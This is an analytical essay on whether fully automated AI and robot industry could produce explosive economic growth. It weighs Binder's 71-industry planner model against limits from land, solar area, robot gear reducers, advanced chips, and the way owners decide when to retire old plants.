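AI might also raise production before robots are good enough to replace people. Davidson and Hadshar expect a first phase in which AI directs human workers, for example through cameras and microphones. In their rough estimate, published by Forethought, workers could become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, while the number of manual workers could double as people leave office jobs. Together, this would raise output about tenfold.

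That estimate seems optimistic. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, but some of their advantage probably comes from better equipment or more valuable products, which advice alone cannot provide. If even part of the gain is real, though, much of it would come from factories that already exist. Old buildings would then be more productive for a while, and the first new automated plants would face stronger competition.

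### Who would buy the output

Extra factories need customers as well as workers. In 2009 the United States had millions of unemployed people and plenty of idle capacity, yet nearly all private investment went to replacing existing capital. So a shortage of workers cannot be the only reason firms don't build more factories. If robots took most jobs, many people might have less to spend just as production became much easier.

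Binder argues that demand would take a long time to run out. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would require more than ten times today's physical output. People would also want things most of them can't afford now, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care.

This shows that people would have uses for the output, but not that they could pay for it without wages. Consumer demand would depend on who owned the machines and how much governments taxed the owners and shared the proceeds.

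Much of the early output would go to other producers rather than to consumers. Steelmakers would sell to machine builders, and machine builders to new steelworks, for as long as investors expected the extra capacity to be valuable. Governments might pay for more capacity for military reasons, even if they expected no customers for its output. Binder imagines two equally large countries that could each grow by 80% a year. If one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would have about twice the industrial output of the second after two years. A government that feared its rival would find it hard to accept such a gap.

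New plants could overtake old ones even if saturated markets later ended the boom. Once output had doubled twice, the old economy would account for at most a quarter of it.

### From a possible rate to a forecast

A maximum growth rate is not an estimate of how likely that growth is. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) also examines the conditions under which automation could produce explosive growth, but gives no probability.

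In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30% above its previous peak. They think high confidence is unjustified, because the prediction applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. Binder's figures are not directly comparable with the 30% threshold because he counts physical output. He does not convert it to GDP, since the prices of manufactured goods would collapse.

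Binder is more confident that rapid growth would follow if full automation arrived. He thinks slow adoption would delay that growth by a few years at most, which is small compared with the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also expects regulation to slow growth but not prevent it, because if one state banned robots, investors would build in another, and a country that allowed them would soon be much richer than those that didn't. The production data cannot confirm this prediction about politics.

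Binder argues in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. That would be true if labour were the only important input that industry cannot manufacture. But growth could also slow in a fully automated economy if land or another fixed input became scarce.

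## The case that land and other fixed inputs take over as the limit

An automated economy could build more robots, steelworks and power stations, but not more land. If each new factory had to use a smaller or worse site than the last, it would add less output, and growth would slow even though machines did all the work. People who hold this view can agree that old buildings matter little, but they expect land, or another input that investment cannot increase, to limit growth.

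Several economic models of automation allow land and other fixed inputs to limit growth. *GATE* (2025), which simulates the effects of AI automation on growth, can include inputs that no one can accumulate. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) lists land, location, energy connections, human attention and specialised computing capacity as inputs whose supply is fixed or slow to adjust. A slow input, such as a grid connection that takes years to arrive, delays growth, which can resume once the connection is made. A fixed input instead becomes scarcer relative to other inputs as they grow.

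### Why substitution matters more than land's share

Suppose land earns 10% of all income and the other 90% goes to capital, including robots. Let K be the amount of capital relative to its starting level, and let land stay fixed at 1. The effect of increasing K depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

If the elasticity is 1, then

output = K^0.9

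Output per unit of capital is K^(−0.1), so capital has to grow by a factor of 2^10, or about a thousandfold, before each machine produces half as much as at the start.

If the elasticity is 0.5, the formula becomes

output = 1 / (0.9/K + 0.1)

As K grows, 0.9/K shrinks towards zero and output approaches a limit of 1/0.1, or ten times its starting level. Output per unit of capital has already halved when K reaches 11.

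| Capital, relative to the start | Output if the elasticity is 2 | Output if the elasticity is 1 | Output if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 83 | 63 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 816 | 501 | 9.9 |

The elasticity hardly matters for the first doubling of capital but is decisive once capital has grown a hundredfold. Land's starting share matters much less. If land earned 5% of income instead of 10%, an elasticity of 0.5 would cap output at 20 times its starting level, and output per unit of capital would halve once capital had grown 21-fold. With the same 5% share and an elasticity of 1, capital would have to grow a millionfold for the same halving. Land's small share of today's economy therefore does not rule out land becoming the limit.

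If capital substitutes poorly for land, growth would slow, but old buildings would still lose most of their importance. In an economy whose capital initially grows at a continuously compounded 60% a year, after replacing the 6% that wears out, capital would grow 11-fold in four years if land were unlimited. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and land, and land initially earning 10% of income, this would take about five and a half years. By then, capital from before the boom would make up less than a tenth of the stock. Growth would then fade, and would stop when output reached about nine times its starting level, because all investment would go to replacing worn-out capital.

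The right elasticity for an automated economy is unknown, and evidence from other settings is mixed. *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production?* (Wilde, 2012) estimates it for pre-industrial England using the timing of plague epidemics, which suddenly reduced the number of workers. The estimate is significantly less than 1, which supports the pessimistic case. However, the paper also finds evidence that scarcity leads people to invent ways of using less land, so a limit that looks strict at any one time may not hold over a long period.

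A modern version of the question is how much more developers build on a plot when land becomes expensive. Estimates of this elasticity conflict, and Ahlfeldt and McMillen (2014) set out to reconcile them in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Substitution between Land and Capital*. Even a reliable estimate for buildings would not cover other uses of land, such as growing food and generating solar power.

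The same arithmetic appears in arguments about tasks that AI cannot do well. Jones and Tonetti (2026) describe in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* how "weak links" among tasks limit growth. Full automation would remove the weak links in labour, but land could still be a weak link.

### Hammond's knife-edge argument

The economist Samuel Hammond thinks forecasts of explosive growth depend on a delicate assumption. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he discusses the AK model, which gives capital an exponent of exactly 1. If the exponent is even slightly below 1, each new machine adds less than the last and growth eventually stops, while any exponent above 1 makes growth accelerate without limit. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and Hammond regards explosive growth as a trivial consequence of it.

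Hammond does not discuss land, but land is an obvious reason for the exponent to be below 1. In the example above, land's 10% share reduces the exponent to 0.9.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that an exponent on capital below 1 need not prevent explosive growth, because new technology can compensate. In their model, growth accelerates if that exponent and a measure of the returns to research add up to more than 1. They take 0.32 for the research measure from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, so the exponent on capital only has to exceed about 0.68. If the elasticity of substitution is 1, land and other fixed inputs could then earn almost a third of income without preventing explosive growth.

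Hammond doubts that the 0.32 estimate would continue to hold. He cites Bloom's finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, and expects the returns to extra research to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. But the estimate already allows for ideas becoming harder to find, so his objection depends on whether it would still apply in an economy with vastly more researchers, which past data cannot show.

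If the exponent on capital is slightly below one, growth also slows only gradually over the first decade or two. With an exponent of 0.9, capital that initially grows by 60% a year would still grow by 46% a year after a tenfold expansion and by 27% after a thousandfold one. On the same assumptions about wear, growth would stop only once capital had multiplied about 26 billion times, and something else would surely stop it long before then.

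If machines are a poor substitute for land, the limit is more damaging because the effective exponent keeps falling as capital grows. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the exponent starts at 0.9, drops below 0.68 when capital has grown about fourfold, and reaches 0.45 when it has grown 11-fold. The 0.68 threshold is therefore much less reassuring in this case. However, the threshold matters only for whether growth accelerates, and new plant could still overtake old plant while growth was slowing.

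### How much land and sunlight there is

A fixed input limits how large an economy can become, not how fast it gets there. Hammond quotes the historian Ian Morris, who points out that ordinary growth would also run into limits. If world output keeps growing by about 3.5% a year, it will be some 30 times larger in a century, and Morris says the resources we use now would not be enough to support that. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same size in five years, with far less time to find substitutes.

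Erdil and Besiroglu begin with a rough historical estimate of how likely such a limit is. Economic growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farming societies, and one important bottleneck, slow population growth, appeared during that speedup. If bottlenecks keep appearing at that rate, there is a 40% chance of another before growth becomes ten times faster. A single past bottleneck is very weak evidence, and after looking at particular resources, they put the true probability well below 40%.

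Their figures suggest there is a lot of room to build. Towns, roads and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If automated industry could use a tenth of the habitable land, it would have nearly seven times the area that is now built up. They also estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much power as the world consumes.

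Solar panels can capture only part of that sunlight. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4: Cheap Power* describes a thin panel with an efficiency of 25% that would deliver about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, averaged over day and night. At that rate, panels on all the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, roughly 330 times the 18 terawatts the world uses now.

| Energy use, relative to today | Area of panels (million km²) | Share of the world's land | Years to reach this level at one doubling a year |
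|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3% | 3.3 |
| 32 | 14 | 10% | 5 |
| 100 | 45 | 30% | 6.6 |

The areas are approximate. Solar farms leave gaps between rows so that panels do not shade each other, which can more than double the land they need, and not all land is sunny. But an electric economy would need less energy to do the same work, because engines and boilers waste much of the energy in their fuel. Some of the power could also come from sources other than solar.

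The table still shows that land would probably become scarce first for power generation, which could run short while there was still plenty of space for factories. Supplying ten times today's energy from the sun would take about three times the area of all existing built-up land. At a hundred times, solar panels would have to compete with farms and forests for huge areas of land.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude from all the limits they consider that world output has room to grow about a hundredfold. They say this would allow explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold expansion takes about 17 and a half years at 30% a year, and less than seven at one doubling a year. So even if resources are as plentiful as their generous estimate implies, they would support only a short boom unless technology made better use of them.

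They also consider whether physical capital could be the bottleneck, because it takes time to build. China sustained growth of about 10% a year and reached 15% at times, so they think 30% is not far-fetched for an economy with AI to help it adjust. Hammond objects that China was catching up from a low base. He compares faster growth to a car's acceleration, which passengers can survive from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but not from 60 to 600. This argument is about speed and institutions rather than fixed inputs.

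Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that bottlenecks of this kind are "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They accept that they might be wrong, and that growth might speed up only briefly without reaching 30% a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder is more confident that natural resources alone would not prevent rapid growth, but he does not analyse land.

### What a site adds to the cost

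Land can be plentiful and still expensive where firms want it. How much this affects new plant depends on the site's share of a project's cost.

To illustrate with round numbers, a factory with buildings and machines worth $500 million might occupy a 200-acre site. If rural land costs $10,000 an acre, the site costs $2 million, or 0.4% of the total. Even if the price of land rose fiftyfold, the project would cost only about a fifth more. On the edge of a rich city, where land might cost $2 million an acre, a site that size would cost $400 million, nearly as much as the factory.

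Solar farms are more sensitive to the price of land. An acre of Binder's panels, with no gaps between them, would have a peak capacity of about one megawatt. At $1 per watt, the equipment would cost $1 million an acre, and land at $10,000 an acre would add 1%. A fiftyfold rise in the price of land would raise the project's total cost by almost half. Gaps between the panels would make the effect larger.

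Full automation would increase the site's share of the cost even if land prices stayed the same. If robots built the $500 million factory for $50 million, its $2 million site would account for 4% of the cost instead of 0.4%. Firms would then have a stronger reason to save land, for example by building upwards.

### Building upwards and moving away

A factory can get more floor space from a plot by adding storeys, but materials then have to move between floors and the upper floors must carry heavy machines, as in the old multi-storey mills. Cheap construction and robotic handling would reduce both problems, and an owner could put light assembly upstairs and furnaces on the ground floor. Stacking solar panels would not capture more sunlight, because the top layer would shade the one below.

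Moving to cheap land could help much more. Most factories today need to be within commuting distance of workers, and those workers need homes, schools and shops. A factory staffed by robots could operate in a desert where nobody wants to live. Binder says, in discussing regulation, that an automated economy could be built "almost anywhere", and the point applies equally to land.

The farther solar power has to travel, the longer a system takes to generate as much energy as its construction used. Binder estimates this time for a very light system of panels, batteries and cables that needs to last only a year. It is 4.3 days if the power is used on the spot, 10.4 days if it is sent 1,000 kilometres, and 28.4 days if it is sent 3,000 kilometres. The design is hypothetical and uses some technology that no one has yet produced at scale, so the comparison is more useful than the exact numbers.

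Long power lines would therefore be expensive in a fast-growing economy. Firms could avoid most of them by putting energy-intensive plants next to the panels, but they would still have to bring in ore and send out steel. Some sites would also need new railways, water pipelines or ports. Investment can cover these costs, so an economy can gain space by spending capital on remote land, though it gets less space for the same capital as the best remote sites fill up.

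### Container ports as a test of moving to new land

Container shipping was a better technology than the one it replaced, but it needed much more land. Before the late 1950s, dockworkers moved cargo piece by piece, and just unloading a ship in San Francisco could take seven to ten days. With standard-size containers, large cranes could unload and reload a ship within 48 hours. But a terminal this fast needed large open areas beside the wharf to store the containers.

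*All aboard* (Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) studied the change using ship movements in 553 port cities between 1950 and 1990. The Port of Seattle's area grew fourfold between 1961 and 1973, and the land it used per unit of cargo almost doubled. San Francisco's old piers were next to a densely built city and had no room to expand. Ports in that position struggled, and many eventually failed.

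Ducruet and colleagues compared ports with different natural depths to separate the effect of containers from other changes in these cities. Container ships were larger than older ships, so deep water became an advantage only once containers spread. Deeper ports attracted more shipping from 1970 onwards, but not before. The increase was smaller where the sea, wetlands or steep hills left less land to build on.

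Many ports solved the problem by moving away from the city centre. Between 1953 and 2017, existing ports expanded outwards by about one kilometre on average, while new terminals opened about nine kilometres further out. Shipping companies adopted the new technology worldwide within roughly two decades. They did not have to wait for the old piers to wear out because new terminals could take over the business.

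Ducruet and colleagues fitted a model of the world economy to these data. In the model, containers in ports raised the world's welfare by 3.4%, but the additional land that ports used cost 0.28% of world output, which made the gain about 8% smaller than if land had been free. Land affected which cities gained shipping much more than it affected whether the world benefited.

This gives some support to the idea that new plant can go where there is space. Factories should be easier to place than ports, which need deep water and a coast. But containerisation was a single expansion that needed a tiny part of the world's land, so it does not show what would happen if every industry kept doubling its demand for sites.

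### Land rents in the Industrial Revolution

Britain's Industrial Revolution is a better test of whether a whole economy can stop being limited by land. In 1560, two centuries before it began, people in England and Wales got most of their power from muscles and most of their heat from wood. Food for workers and horses had to be grown on land, as did firewood, so most energy depended on how much land was available.

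Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages, population, capital and land rents to estimate how much land mattered to production in England. They assume that the rent of a field equals what it adds to output. If land had stayed as important as before, rapid growth in population and capital after 1760 should have driven rents up steeply. Rents rose only modestly. (An online essay about this research, *Explosive growth from substitution*, calls them "close to flat", which is a slight exaggeration.)

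Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that the economy became much less dependent on land. Before 1760, a 1% increase in land would have raised output by about 0.54%, compared with only 0.29% by 1860. They estimate that this change explains much of the period's faster growth, which economists would otherwise attribute to a general rise in productivity.

Coal was the main reason. Energy use in England and Wales was nearly 11 times higher in 1850 than in 1700, and coal provided almost all of the increase. Energy from animals, people, wood, wind and water rose by only about 70%. English rents may overstate the change somewhat, because Britain also imported cotton and food grown on land elsewhere.

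The episode shows that a seemingly permanent limit can be overcome. A forecaster in 1560 who assumed that heat and power would always need fields and forests would have greatly underestimated how far England could grow. In terms of the earlier calculation, steam engines changed the production formula itself, rather than just the inputs to a formula with the same elasticity.

England's history is weaker evidence that an automated economy would escape the land limit in time. Land's importance took about a century to fall from 0.54 to 0.29, and coal already supplied half of England's energy in 1700. If output doubled every year, a new way to save land would have to spread within a few years. Binder expects AI to transform technology within the first few doublings, because AI researchers would soon far outnumber human ones. That could speed up invention enormously, but no one can know in advance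 whether the inventions would save land.

Not every technological revolution makes land less important. The same online essay notes that farming raised productivity enormously but left people as dependent on land as before. Switching from coal and gas to solar power would partly reverse the Industrial Revolution, because energy would again come from the surface of the Earth. Solar panels convert a far larger share of sunlight into useful energy than trees do, so land would limit energy use only at a much higher level. Nuclear power would need less land but would bring other constraints.

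### Scarce land and scarce land near people

Automated industry needs land, but usually not the land where people want to live. High land prices are mostly due to location, so empty desert costs almost nothing even though its supply is as fixed as that of land in central London.

High land prices would be an unreliable sign that industry was running out of room. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* models consumers who divide their spending between an automated good, an asset in fixed supply and everything else. In this model, automation raises the rent of the fixed asset exactly when it reduces total spending on the automated good.

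Suppose the price of manufactured goods halves. A family that buys 50% more of them spends 25% less on them, and can offer the difference for a house near the sea. If most families do this, rents rise even though factories have all the land they need. A family that buys three times as many goods spends 50% more on them and has less left for housing. The effect on rents therefore depends on how much more people want to buy when goods become cheap.

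Some automated facilities would have to compete for land near people. A warehouse that delivers within an hour has to be near its customers, and a hospital has to be near its patients. Replacing these buildings could remain slow and expensive while remote industry expanded rapidly. Zoning and permits would often make the land harder to get.

Moving industry out of cities could also release land for other uses. Ducruet and colleagues simulated port building in other countries that took about half of Singapore's shipping. Singapore's output rose by 1% in the simulation, because more productive businesses used the land and workers that its port no longer needed. An old factory in a crowded city might be worth less than the land under it, which would give its owner a reason to close it long before it wore out.

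## Whether today's industries can produce the new capital quickly

A country would need machine tools, steel and construction firms to build thousands of automated factories. The United States has little of this capacity for its size, because most of its capital serves consumers. This shortage would exist even if every American factory were new, because it comes from what the existing capital can make.

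In the simple model of an automated sector, all output is interchangeable, so the model leaves out the shortage. Binder has also modelled the transition industry by industry, which gives the most direct estimate of how much the inherited capital stock would slow growth.

### Machines that make machines

Suppose a country's power stations are worth $100 billion and its machine makers' factories are worth $5 billion. Each dollar's worth of these factories can produce a dollar of new capital a year, either for power stations or for more machine making. If the machine makers sold all their output to the power companies, doubling the country's power stations would take 20 years.

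These industries could build the power stations much sooner by expanding their own plant first. If they reinvested everything they made, their plant would grow about twentyfold in three years, to $100 billion. They could then build $100 billion of power stations in the fourth year.

The next doubling would be quicker. The country would need another $200 billion of power stations, but its machine makers would already have $100 billion of plant. They could double that plant in about eight months and build the power stations in the following year.

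The example ignores wear and the electricity that machine makers use. But it shows why the first doubling takes longest, and why the early steps hardly depend on the final goal. If the country wanted $100 billion of shoe factories instead, its best plan would still start with the same three years of making machines.

### A planner with 71 industries

Binder uses a simplified version of the 2017 input-output tables, with 71 industries, because the version with about 400 made the calculation too slow. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each industry produces and how much new capital it receives, within two limits:

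output of each industry ≤ what its installed capital can produce

new capital ≤ output − inputs used up − replacement of worn-out capital − consumption

The second limit applies to each good separately, so a surplus of haircuts can't make up for a shortage of lathes. The planner may leave any industry idle. Household consumption stays at today's level, so nobody becomes poorer. Net exports also stay the same, which means American industry has to produce all the extra capital.

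The planner tries to make the economy as large as possible by the end of the period, and to have its industries in the proportions that allow the fastest growth by then. A different goal would give nearly the same plan, according to the turnpike theorem, which the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow set out in 1958. Someone who wants as much electricity or as many shoes as possible in the distant future should first move to the fastest-growing mix of industries, much as a driver on a long trip goes out of the way to reach a motorway. They should keep that mix for most of the period and switch to the desired goods near the end.

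The theorem applies to long time horizons, though, so a planner who cared only about electricity over the next three years might double it slightly sooner than Binder's planner does.

### How long the first doublings take

In the model, machinery and metal production double within months, because the United States makes so little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, including electricity, are the slowest of the industries that matter most for growth, because they are already a large part of the economy and take a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats the output of utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since every industry uses energy.

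| Assumptions | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple | Years until they reach eight times today's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plant used as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Expected robot and computing costs, plant used as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Expected costs, plant used day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These times assume that new capital starts work immediately. Allowing for construction would raise the shortest first doubling from 2.4 years to about four.

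In the middle row, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By the third, the mix of industries is nearly right, and growth is close to that case's maximum of one doubling every 1.3 years. Today's utility plant would then supply no more than an eighth of the total, even if all of it were still running.

Running plants day and night shortens the first doubling by almost two years. Old factories speed up the transition because they make the first generation of new machines, and most could make more than they do. According to the data in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, construction firms work about 40 of the week's 168 hours and mines about 46, while utilities already run for the equivalent of 140. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from the firms that supply new power stations rather than from existing stations.

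The 4.3 years in the middle row is close to the simple model's 4.5 years, which assumed that investors put in 13% of output and the automated sector grew by 60% a year. The results agree partly by luck, because two differences between the models offset each other. The simple model leaves out the shortage of machine makers, which makes it too fast, but it is slowed by limiting investment to 13% of output, while the planner reinvests everything above today's consumption.

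### How much people would have to save

If plants run day and night and consumption stays at today's level, investment in the model passes 60% of output by the second year and approaches 90% by the fourth. Private investment in the United States is now about 18% of GDP. The model's economy quadruples while people consume no more than they do today. Binder doesn't think any real country would accept that for long, so he also limits the share of output that the planner can save.

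| Limit on saving | Years until utilities double | Years until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| 50% of output | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 30% of output | 3.8 | 6.6 |

If people saved only 20%, which is close to what Americans invest now, the first doubling would take just under six years. Saving more than about 70% wouldn't speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. All these figures assume that capital is used day and night and takes no time to build, so the same savings rates would give slower growth with today's working hours.

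Another version of the model lets consumption rise. Consumption can't rise immediately, because several industries already sell their whole surplus to households and have nothing left for expansion. If it starts to grow after a year, the first doubling takes up to about 3.2 years.

A market economy would have to find these savings without a planner. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would become more expensive at first. Higher prices would encourage owners to restart idle factories, and factories might employ more people during the boom than before it. Some families would also buy less because of the higher prices, which the model rules out. The economy could therefore build new capital faster in the early years than it does in the model, but families could live less comfortably.

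### What the planner gains by demolishing old buildings

Most of the roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets in the United States is in housing, shops, offices, healthcare and other sectors that a fast-growing economy would need in much smaller proportions. If this capital were tying up resources that new factories needed, dismantling it ought to speed up growth.

Binder tested this by letting the planner demolish any industry's capital at any time. Official data divide each industry's capital into components such as construction work, machinery and electronics, and demolition makes a fraction of each component available for new capital. For example, if a shop consists of $8 million of construction and $2 million of equipment, and the planner can recover half, giving it up provides $4 million of construction and $1 million of equipment for use elsewhere. The calculation also covers conversion,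 since reusing a building saves the construction industry some of the work of putting up another.

Demolition brings the first doubling of utilities forward by a few months at most, even when the planner can recover an unrealistically large fraction of the demolished capital. The gain is small because most existing capital is producing things people use, so dismantling it would reduce consumption, and because much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories. Letting households postpone purchases of durable goods hardly helps either, because durable goods make up less than 2% of consumption.

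This is good evidence against one version of the turnover argument, in which the economy has to wait for old capital to wear out before it has the resources to build new capital.

Real developers usually demolish a building because they want the site, which may come with a grid connection, a railway siding or permission to run a factory. The model has no land, so the demolition test cannot detect any benefit from reusing a site. The model also has no owners. Its planner builds a new steelworks whenever growth requires one, but a steelmaker whose old plant still earns money might choose not to build a competitor to it. David's explanation of slow electrification depended on that kind of choice, so the test is not evidence against it.

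### What the planner knows and the model leaves out

The planner knows in advance how much of everything the economy will need. A real machine-tool maker would have to bet on an enormous expansion, and could go bankrupt if the boom ended early.

Wars show how fast industries can grow when governments guarantee the demand. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, gives several examples. American production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War accelerated it to 2.8-fold. Synthetic rubber production grew 4.65-fold a year, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing. American and European production of artillery shells has grown only 1.7-fold a year in response to the war in Ukraine. An industry would take 2.7 years to grow sixteenfold at the fighter planes' rate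 and 5.2 years at the shells' rate.

The wartime rates may be hard to match. Wartime governments could order car factories to make military vehicles, and they concentrated on a limited range of products. An automated economy would need machinery, metals, electronics and power to grow together. But wartime factories needed workers, and the profits from automation might attract more investment than any war.

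The model also assumes that AI and robots can do all the work from the first day. In practice, Binder expects some delay while investors hesitate and automated builders gain experience. But he thinks the economy would already have moved towards making capital goods by the time full automation arrived, which would save time. The early phase that Forethought describes, in which AI directs human workers, could help in the same way if much of the extra output were machinery.

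The model assumes that each industry keeps using its 2017 production methods. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, better choices among known methods could roughly double the maximum growth rate, so that a mature automated economy would double in size every four to eight months. American manufacturers have spent seven decades replacing workers with machines, and they now need more capital per unit of output than they did in 1947. If robot labour were cheap, some older methods would be worth reviving.

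Fixed methods make the model too optimistic about energy, however, because the power stations of 2017 burned mostly fossil fuels. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, running the economy on electricity from today's solar panels lowers the maximum growth rate from 115% to 48% a year, in a version of the model that excludes the offices and services only human workers need. Existing kinds of power stations take about a month to produce output worth as much as their own capital and its inputs, while solar power takes 1.6 years. Utilities are already the slowest of the key industries in the transition, so the first doubling would probably take longer if the new power were solar.

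Permits are also missing, so the planner can start any number of power stations on the same day.

### Robots and the gears inside them

Binder's model divides the economy into only 71 industries, so a shortage of one particular part may not show up in it. For example, the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing, according to Denain and Rivière. In the model, with plants running day and night, the United States has more than 20 million robots by about the fourth year.

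Denain and Rivière asked how fast production of humanoid robots could grow if the robots became good enough at the end of 2027 for demand to be almost unlimited. They think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Anything above 15 million would require unusual luck.

The scarcest parts of a humanoid robot are precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Cameras, batteries and ordinary bearings would not be a problem. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, and current world production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any. The 71-industry tables count reducers as machinery, so in Binder's model a surplus of other machinery, such as tractors, could make up for a shortage of reducers.

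Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. They do not require clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think production could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers each, but simpler grippers could often be enough for warehouse work and light manufacturing.

Tesla's experience suggests that even starting production is difficult. Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that by 22 July 2026 the company had not disclosed any production units of its Optimus robot. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told analysts that "there is no existing supply chain" for the robot.

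Binder finds his robot numbers broadly similar to Epoch AI's, but his figure of 20 million is the number of robots in use, while Epoch AI estimates annual production. Suppose production rose steadily from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to the rates that Denain and Rivière give for 2030, then doubled once more in the fourth year. The world would have made 4 to 7 million humanoids in the clearly achievable case and 12 to 22 million in the plausible one. Binder's figure, which covers only the United States, is near the top of the higher range. However, Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, so they leave out any acceleration from robots that build robots.

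Having fewer robots than the model predicts might not matter much at first. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* assumes that one robot working around the clock replaces about four full-time workers. Five million robots could then do the work of 20 million people, roughly the number who now work in American manufacturing and construction.

### Whether advanced chips are the hidden limit

Some readers of Binder's work think advanced chips would be harder to scale up than anything else an automated economy needs. A chip factory can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. TSMC in Taiwan made 90% of advanced chips in 2024. The most advanced chips also depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

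*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by someone who spent more than three years building and deploying AI in chip factories, predicts that chip production would speed up only slightly even if capable humanoid robots arrived tomorrow. Production would grow by 8.4 to 9.1% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7%. Production of advanced chips would grow by about 17 or 18% a year instead of 14%, and would still take more than four years to double. The writer calls these figures a guess based on experience. Few new chip factories could open within three years anyway, so the forecast is little guide to how fast production could grow later.

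Binder, writing online as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small part of the capital an automated economy needed, even if they cost far more than he expected. He argued that the industry could make up for long lead times by expanding more. He admitted that he had not investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector.

Capital can limit production if its supply grows too slowly, even though it makes up only a small share of costs. In an input-output model, industries use inputs in fixed proportions, so running out of an input that accounts for 1% of costs stops production just as surely as running out of one that accounts for half.

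More detailed tables would not necessarily reveal the problem. The version with 398 industries has separate figures for what chipmakers buy, but *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* takes capital per dollar of output from data on only about 70 industries. It therefore assigns chipmakers the average for all electronics, although a chip factory needs far more equipment than a plant that assembles computers. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* adds time for starting up new chip factories and the 90 days an advanced chip spends in production. It still finds very fast growth, but for a mature economy that already has enough chip factories.

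A better defence of Binder's position is that the first few doublings might not require many chips. He assumes that one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 workers. At that rate, replacing the whole American workforce of about 160 million would take 1.2 million servers, or roughly ten million chips, and Nvidia already sells millions a year. After four doublings the economy would need about 16 times as many, and one of Binder's critics suggests that chips might become the limit at that point.

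If each worker needed a hundred times as much computing, which is within Carlsmith's range, the first ten million chips would have to be a billion. djbinder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth greatly, at least for a while. On his central estimate, a few years of chip production at current rates could support the first doubling. At a hundred times that estimate, chips would run short almost immediately, no matter how many steelworks and power stations the country had built.

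## When owners keep, convert or abandon old buildings

Binder's planner has no old plant to protect, but real steelworks and warehouses have owners, and how long a building lasts depends on their decisions as well as on wear. A factory with a sound roof may close because nobody can run it at a profit, while one with a leaky roof stays open for decades. The retirement rate d in the old-share formula therefore depends partly on prices, many of which would change under full automation.

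### Salter's rule

In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the Australian economist W. E. G. Salter argued that plants of very different ages can compete in the same industry because their owners have different costs to cover. The owner of an old plant can't get back the money already spent on it, so the plant is worth running as long as it earns more than its operating costs, such as wages, materials and energy. Someone considering a new plant hasn't yet spent the money, and will build only if the expected revenue covers the plant's full cost and a normal profit. Harcourt, in *The Systemic Downside of Flexible Labour Market Regimes*, argues that Salter's reasoning applies to services as well as manufacturing.

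An owner who follows Salter's rule replaces a plant when

operating cost of old plant > operating cost of new plant + yearly capital charge

The capital charge spreads the price of the new plant over time:

yearly capital charge = (interest rate + depreciation rate) × price of new plant

The interest rate here means the return that the owner could earn by investing the same money elsewhere.

Competition can close an old plant even if its owner would prefer to keep it. Ab. Rashid (1991), in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity*, explains that the full cost of the best new plants sets the market price. New firms enter until the price falls to that level, and any old plant with operating costs above that price then loses money on everything it makes. A steelmaker might put off building a modern mill to protect its old one, but that works only until a competitor builds one.

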